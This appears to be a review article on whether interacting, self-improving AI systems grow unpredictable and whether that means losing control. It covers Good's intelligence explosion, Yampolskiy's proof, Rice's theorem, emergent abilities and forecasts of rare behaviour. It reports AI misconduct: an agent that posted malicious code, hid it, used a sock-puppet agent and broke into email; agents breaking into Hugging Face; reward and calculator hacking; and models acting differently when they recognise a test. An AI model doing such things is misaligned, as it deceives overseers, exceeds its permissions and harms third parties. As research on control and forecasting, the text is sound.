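# Predictability of interacting, self-improving AI systems and the possibility of loss of control

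## The question and the argument behind it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer steer or correct what AI systems do. Writers on the subject have described several ways it might come about. In one of the oldest, AI systems grow more capable, act on one another and improve themselves until people can no longer foresee what the systems will do, and people lose control as a result. This argument treats unpredictability and loss of control as one condition, but each can occur without the other. A person may be unable to predict what a system will do next and still be able to stop it and repair the damage. People may also lose the ability to steer the combined behavior of thousands of systems, even though each system is predictable on its own.

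An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, an agent asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays.

Agents form a group when one agent's actions become part of another's environment. Suppose ten thousand households each send an agent to buy tickets for the same concert. The agents' bids move the price they are responding to, and nobody decides the price at which the concert sells out. Individual behaviour is what one agent does in one run, and aggregate behaviour is what the group does as a whole, such as the price that results from its bids.

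An AI system self-improves when it changes itself, or helps build its successor, so that later versions are more capable. A small example is a customer-service assistant that reviews complaints each week and rewrites its own instructions. A large example is an AI system that writes the code a company uses to train its next AI system.

### From Good's machine to teams of agents

The worry about losing control of thinking machines is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (recorded in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described how this might happen. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton".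 They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

Three years later, Good (1965) stated the idea in the form that has lasted, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

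Good meant this hopefully. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But the famous passage, which Gizmodo reprinted, also requires the machine to be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often drop. Good asked of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The 1965 paper therefore raises both the difficulty of prediction and doubts about control, though Good did not derive one from the other. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew more attention to the difficulty of prediction. Vinge's 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", republished by The Decoder, quotes Good and describes writers who tried to extrapolate technology and "felt an opaque wall across the future".

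Good wrote about a single machine, but AI development today is more spread out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any chain in which one AI system helps to create the next, whether humans do almost all of the work or none of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. It adds that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself show that this is happening.

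AI is doing a growing share of the labour. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a claim by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports company figures that by August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Only one of the available figures directly concerns the feedback itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made as much benchmark progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace,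 and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the report and, as Salvaggio points out, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

Groups of agents have also grown. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced it by November. These agents worked for one employer on one problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers the less orderly case, in which agents with different owners interact in markets and shared software. Its researchers think it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber all interactions involving people before anyone understands what makes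 those between agents go well.

### The four premises

Put in its strongest and simplest form, the argument from unpredictability to loss of control has four premises:

1. The more capable a system is, the harder its acts are to predict.
2. Interaction makes a group of systems harder to predict than its members.
3. Self-improvement changes systems faster than people can measure them.
4. What people cannot predict, they cannot control.

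The conclusion is that interacting, self-improving AI systems will pass out of human control.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the most explicit defender of Premise 1. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its goals. But he grants that statistical forecasts of such a system can beat chance, and that people may foresee the outcome of its actions without foreseeing the steps that lead there.

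For premise 2, Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who hold that complex agents show some behaviours "only through interaction with the world and with other agents". If that is right, no amount of testing an agent alone in a laboratory would reveal those behaviours. Anthropic makes the point more cautiously, saying that quirks that are harmless in one agent "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

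Premise 3 is about time. A test result describes the system as it was when tested, and the system may have changed by the time anyone reads the result. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, lists among the risks that capability "compounds faster than humans can supervise it". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that capability might also outpace a company's own deliberation and society's ability to respond. Research on loss of control already shows some of this lag. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in October 2026, but it covers systems available up to the middle of 2025, which they describe as a generation behind. This lag is in published research, and a company testing its own models every day may be much less far behind.

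Uuk and colleagues also come close to stating premise 4 when they write that "inability to predict a system's actions leads to inability to reliably control these actions". They draw on Yampolskiy, whose *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof of unpredictability as part of a case that advanced AI cannot be controlled. But the review defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system. A failure to predict is then already a loss of control, which makes premise 4 true by definition. The premise is substantive only if control is defined separately from prediction, roughly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, correcting course along the way.

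The wording also leaves a gap between premises 1 and 2, which are that prediction gets *harder*, and premise 4, which is about what people *cannot* predict. A task can get harder for a long time without becoming impossible, and control may need only a rough forecast, or a forecast of one particular thing, such as whether an agent will try to leave the computer it runs on. To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to show that prediction becomes worse than control requires, and that the forecasts that fail are the ones control needs.

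The argument depends more on premise 4 than on any of the first three. Any one of those three, if it held strongly enough, might make a system unpredictable without the other two. But only premise 4 connects unpredictability to loss of control, so if it is false, the first three could all be true and we could conclude nothing about control from them.

Refuting a premise removes one reason to believe in a loss of control, but the conclusion might still be true for other reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that involve one system or many and that come about by accident or by intention. In some, people knowingly release highly autonomous systems; in others, AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Any of these could happen without surprising anyone. For example, a ministry that hands over its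 purchasing, then its hiring, then its budget to AI systems might forecast every step correctly and still end up with no staff who can do the work or check it.

The conclusion also does not specify who loses control of what, or for how long. It could describe a company losing track of an experiment over a weekend, or humanity permanently losing the ability to overrule its AI systems. Evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the second.

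### Three uses of "emergent"

Much of the evidence for these premises is called "emergent behaviour". The phrase generally means behaviour that nobody designed into a system and that the system's parts do not show on their own. Writers on AI use it in three ways, and often cite a finding about one to support a claim about another.

In one use of the word, an ability "emerges" when a larger model has it but a smaller model trained by the same method does not. For example, a small model may fail at adding long numbers while a much larger one succeeds, although nobody set out to teach it addition. This matters mostly for premise 3, because tests of an old version could not have found an ability that appears without warning in a new one.

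Another use of "emergent" concerns groups. Birds form a flock without a leader, and agents may settle on a shared convention or price that none of them was aiming at. This is the word's older scientific sense, which describes the aggregate behaviour of a real whole made of real parts, and it is the sense that premise 2 requires. Such group patterns need not be hard to predict, though. Traffic jams are emergent, and commuters regularly predict them.

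People also use the word for acts by an agent that no one requested and the developers did not intend. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a case from a safety evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on a Claude agent. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers objected, the agent hid what it had done. It then set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the request, and it broke into a maintainer's email. The case involves neither a jump in scale nor a crowd of agents, and it bears on premises 1 and 4. The agent was also trying to get around human objections, which would be worrying even if the developers had predicted it exactly.

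A single event can fall under more than one use. In July 2026, hundreds of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was both unplanned conduct and group conduct.

### Who believes what

The case in the sock-puppet story came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026 he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. Speaking in a personal capacity,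 he put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the stage with him, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. According to Field, Hinton compared human supervision of it to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

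Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work in the same field and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this is fantasy. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He attributes the recent incidents with rogue agents to leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which companies test them (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). In Seoul in October 2026, he made an argument that bears on premise 3, saying that AI advances gradually, in one field after another, so no system with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule people. The Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026) also reports him saying that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. The exception for software is awkward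 for his argument, because software is what AI companies build, and if self-improvement speeds up anywhere, it will be there.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, hold a view between these positions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they side with LeCun in treating the incidents as mainly a security failure, and think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they also think that controlling more capable agents will take new research, and they put more hope in that research than in further work on giving AI systems the right goals. They concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

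## What it means to predict an AI system

Premise 1 is that the acts of a more capable system are harder to predict, and premise 4 is that people cannot control what they cannot predict. Both depend on what counts as a prediction. Act prediction means forecasting the particular steps a system will take. Outcome prediction means forecasting the result it will reach, whatever steps it takes. Distributional prediction means forecasting how often each kind of behaviour will occur over many runs.

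Someone may be able to predict the outcome of an AI system's actions, or how often it takes a given action, without being able to predict its next action. A club player facing a modern chess engine cannot predict its next move with any confidence, but can be almost certain of losing. Someone with records of a few thousand of the engine's games could also say roughly how often it opens with the queen's pawn, but still not know how it will open the next game. Actions can also be easier to predict than outcomes. If a program buys the same lottery numbers every week, anyone can predict its next purchase, but not whether it will win.

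### Knowing the result without the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to explain how people can foresee a result without foreseeing the steps. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot tell whether the car will turn left or right at a given junction, but he can tell that it will reach the airport. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads, but he does not need to know the route or even where they started.

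This state of mind was later called "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about a mind much better than his own. As a system becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. The article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you write down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns, and then replace it with "RandomBlue", which picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably better than any you had seen if Deep Blue makes it, but probably bad if RandomBlue does.

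So someone who knows a system's goal and how competent it is can predict the outcome, even if they are very bad at predicting the individual acts that lead to it. One reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unsurprising and gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

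Knowing the system's goal is the harder of the two requirements for today's AI. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it to win chess games. Developers of trained models instead reward some results during training and hope that the model learns the goal they intended. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that plays a video game. Its designers want it to finish the game but reward it for its score, and it may learn that it scores more by never finishing. Anyone who assumed that the agent shared its designers' goal would then confidently predict the wrong outcome. This mistake is more serious with a more capable agent, which is more likely to achieve its actual goal.

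Someone can correctly predict the outcome a system will reach without knowing what else it will cause. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most of them with bad side effects. Yudkowsky's friend might get him to the airport on time by driving at full speed past a school. To judge whether a system is safe, people often need to know that it will not do certain things on the way to its goal.

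Such exclusions are also act predictions, but they can be much easier than predicting the next move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a chess program might play, but knows that it will not upset the board. The novice can be sure of this because the program can only play moves. An agent with a web browser, a payment card and permission to run code can do much more, so people can rule out less. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did something that their developers had wrongly ruled out.

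### How far ahead, and how wrong

A claim to predict a system must also specify a time horizon and a tolerated error. Suppose a company says its assistant will give wrong medical advice in about 1% of conversations. That may be true next week but no longer true next year. An estimate that is off by a factor of two may be good enough for deciding how many complaints staff to hire, but useless to a hospital. The time horizon matters most in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless.

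OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large trial of distributional prediction. The company took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. It then counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, it repeated the count on real conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

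How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their simulation correctly forecast the direction of the change 84% of the time. This would help a developer who wants to know which problems are getting worse, but the forecast rates themselves can be far off. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and passes this off as a search, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. On the score that the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts as a whole did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had in fact barely changed.

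The trial is also relevant to the forecast horizon, because rates often varied more from week to week during one model's service than between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions during some of those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Still, a forecast that is accurate on release day can go out of date while the same model is in service.

### Why rare acts escape a test

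Distributional prediction is especially difficult for rare acts. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept in one run out of 10,000, and runs are independent. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Expected deletions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | about 95% |
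| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

A team that tests the agent 1,000 times will probably see nothing wrong. If the company then runs it a million times, it should expect about a hundred deletions. Seeing no deletions in 1,000 runs shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000.

The same problem arises at a much larger scale in real deployments. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and warns that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing that failure is the same as in the top row of the table. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a world in which a billion people run agents all the time, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen repeatedly.

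Besides running more tests, researchers have found ways to learn more from each one. A request that gets a harmless answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each request in a small test, then use the ten riskiest requests to extrapolate to the riskiest one in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but it may be enough to warn a developer of a coming problem. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those users will send, but people trying to break a model change their requests until something works.

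*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare, severe behaviour in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, makes variations on them whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after four stages represent about one in 10,000 of the original population. This made it possible to estimate the probability of severe behaviour, such as extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

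The probabilities they found differed a great deal depending on how they generated the prompts. They therefore treat a failure rate as a property of a model and a population of prompts together, and do not present their figures as estimates of what real users would see. The same caution applies to any distributional prediction. A claim that a model fails once in 10,000 runs is about runs of a particular kind, and a new group of users or a new tool can change what kind of runs occur. The model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is in a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified traditional test material as a test almost every time, but classified real conversations that way only about 5% of the time. A failure rate measured on material that the model classifies as a test may not carry over to real use.

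### Yampolskiy's proof

The difficulties so far are practical ones. Yampolskiy argues that prediction fails in principle once a system is more intelligent than any human. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
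4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person. The supposition must therefore be false.

The proof's weak point is its claim that a person who can reproduce the decisions must be equally intelligent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, states the general rule behind the proof. A reader objected that a person with a copy of Deep Blue's program and enough paper could calculate its exact move by hand. This would take an extremely long time, and it would not make the person a great chess player. The Arbital entry allows for this case by saying that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid", a qualification that the proof lacks.

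The qualification makes the argument much stronger but narrows its conclusion to the claim that people cannot work out all of a superintelligence's decisions by unaided thought. Developers could still run a copy of the system and watch what it does. This would give an exact forecast only if the copy received the same inputs and made the same random choices as the original, but an agent operating in the world encounters inputs that nobody has recorded in advance.

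The proof also applies only to predicting *every* decision. Someone who could foresee 95 of every 100 moves by a superhuman chess player would not necessarily play as well, because the other five might decide the game. The proof therefore allows for very accurate but imperfect act prediction. Such accuracy would offer only limited reassurance, because the decisions that people fail to foresee are likely to be the ones where the system has found something they missed.

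The proof also does not hold in every setting. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. Arbital therefore limits the rule to domains too complicated for perfect play. Designers can sometimes take advantage of this by limiting a system's possible outputs. A system that can only answer yes or no has little room for an answer nobody imagined, although people may still be unable to tell which answer it will give or what will follow from it.

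The proof also does not establish the trend in Premise 1, because the premise is about what happens as capability rises and the proof covers only systems beyond the human level. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, and he proposes measuring surprise by how far an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. But he does not derive this rule from the proof, and measurements are needed to determine whether today's models become less consistent as they improve.

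Yampolskiy accepts that the proof still allows outcome and distributional prediction. His literature review includes several forecasts that might hold even for a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer models whose details can be predicted only by running them step by step, though some of these models are predictable at a coarser scale. He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible but that safer AI is still possible, which is a much weaker claim than saying that people will lose control.

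### What no checking program can do

Another argument for unpredictability comes from the theory of computation, and it applies whether or not the system is intelligent. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to argue that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people.

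The proof starts by assuming that a perfect harm-checker exists, which can always correctly determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans. For any program T, we can build a larger program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The larger program causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would tell us whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved is impossible, so the perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

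Harm is one case of a general result, Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any property of what programs *do* that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. No procedure can even tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not apply to facts about how a program is written, such as its length, which are easy to check.

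Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but particular programs can still be predictable. The month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what this program will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Developers need to know about the particular system they have built, and they can design it to be easy to check.

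The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it would not. A gatekeeper could meet the first condition by blocking every program it could not prove safe. It would fail the definition because it would also block many harmless programs, but a safety engineer might still accept it. However, if it blocked nearly everything, there would be little reason to build the machine.

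These theorems also do not support premise 1, because they apply to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle this.

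### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and describe how to build systems to which it doesn't apply. Their main requirement is that the system always stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L of them, and in principle someone could test them all. This is infeasible in practice, because even at 300 bits, roughly a few words of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

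Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs are then certain to pass the judge's check, and nobody has to predict what the network will produce. They say the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm.

Agents bring back the original problem because they run a model over and over, feeding what it has just done into the next step, so the loop may never end. A judge that approves each step may also miss harm that arises from the whole sequence, as when an agent copies out a secret one letter at a time. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee that the agent stops by adding a counter that shuts it down after a set number of steps. This makes the agent checkable in principle but limits how long it can work.

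Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of answer. They concede that engineers already verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but hold that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. It would, they say, need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. CSER disagrees, arguing that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs.

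Developers have so far not followed CSER's suggestion. Today's agents routinely write and run programs, and they are built on trained networks rather than on parts proved safe. Yampolskiy accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify and fully control simple systems, such as a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. His argument is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

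In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues about systems that modify themselves. He agrees that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. But a certificate for the current version does not cover the versions that the system later turns itself into. He applies Rice's theorem to these changes and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. He argues that using a second AI as a supervisor would not help, because any AI able to audit the first would be just as hard to certify.

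This result also covers all possible systems and all possible changes. A developer could forbid any modification that lacks a proof of its safety. A fairly simple program can check a proof, even one that took a very capable program to find, so the supervisor need not be as capable as the system it supervises. Gumbau Mezquita lists this as a possible way to contain a self-modifying system but calls it a sacrifice, because the system could no longer change itself in every way that might be useful. The developer would also have to define "safe" mathematically, and nobody yet knows how to do that for an agent that deals with people.

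## Whether single systems become less predictable as they become more capable

Premise 1 describes a trend, so testing it means comparing weaker models with stronger ones. Researchers have made such comparisons longest for abilities, by trying to predict what a larger model will be able to do before it is trained.

Developers can forecast a larger model's training loss very well. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), following curves called scaling laws that hold over several orders of magnitude. But Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion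 parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and called these abilities "emergent". One case involves a test of whether a model understands a word in its context. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with the same basic design, later beat chance.

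### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. An addition usually counts as right only if every digit is right, so a model that gets most of the digits right still scores zero. According to Quanta Magazine, when they gave credit for partly correct answers, the share of correct digits rose steadily with model size and the jump disappeared.

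A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has *n* steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 13% |
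| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.98, success on a 20-step task rises from about 1% to 12% to 67%. Someone who looked only at whether the whole task was completed would see a model that cannot do it, and then one that usually can.

This explains the jump but does not make it easy to forecast. A forecaster who expects 97% accuracy per step when the true figure is 99% is off by only two percentage points, but on a 100-step task would predict a success rate of 5% when the real rate is 37%. Switching to a score that gives partial credit does not help if only success on the whole task matters, because an agent that gets 19 of 20 steps right may still fail. This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and fix their mistakes, so a forecaster must also predict how well an agent does this.

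Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed close to chance. They thought this explained only part of the effect, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. They also could not use it to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. In some cases, models trained in the same way from different random starting points fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. A developer might then be able to forecast the share of training runs that will produce the ability, but not whether the next run will.

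### Forecasting a particular ability

Developers cannot always forecast a model's abilities from the performance of smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to use or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in another's, although both teams had trained models on some of the same text. Lourie and colleagues present this unpredictability as a problem with current methods that better ones might overcome.

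A better method appeared in November 2026. Small models often score zero on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of its words blanked out. They measure accuracy at many levels of help and fit one curve to all the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

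accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the βs are fitted numbers. More help and more scale have the same kind of effect, so a small model with a large hint provides information about a large model with none. To make the forecast, they set H to zero and C to the size of the larger model.

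Across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a model's score on school mathematics problems to within 3 points from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. The ordinary method's forecast was 13 points too low. So at least some of the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues described came from the forecasting method. But the new method needs a test and, usually, worked solutions, and developers who want to know whether a future model could design a new kind of weapon may have neither.

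Larger models are also easier to predict in one respect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many random combinations of training settings, such as how fast the model learns. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The outcome of training therefore depended less on choices that developers might get wrong. These models are tiny by today's standards, yet estimating the scaling law accurately still took about 256 combinations at each size. The researchers also warn that small errors compound when anyone extends such a law to much larger models.

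Developers' changes to a model after its main training run add more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of capability based on computing power work well in controlled experiments but often fail in realistic ones. One reason is that later rounds of training can bring out a model's latent abilities, so two models that used similar amounts of computation may perform very differently.

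All these methods forecast scores on tests that someone has thought to write. Ganguli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model may have areas of competence that its developers don't know about until a user happens to ask about them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues also say that larger models tend to be harder to characterise. This supports premise 1, because developers have more to find out about a model that can do more.

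### Consistent and scattered errors

Abilities are only part of what people want to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Their errors are equally large, but only the first model's next answer is predictable. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

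They measured this share for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula for probabilities. For software repairs, they used which automated tests each attempt passed.

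The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median had markedly more scattered errors than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

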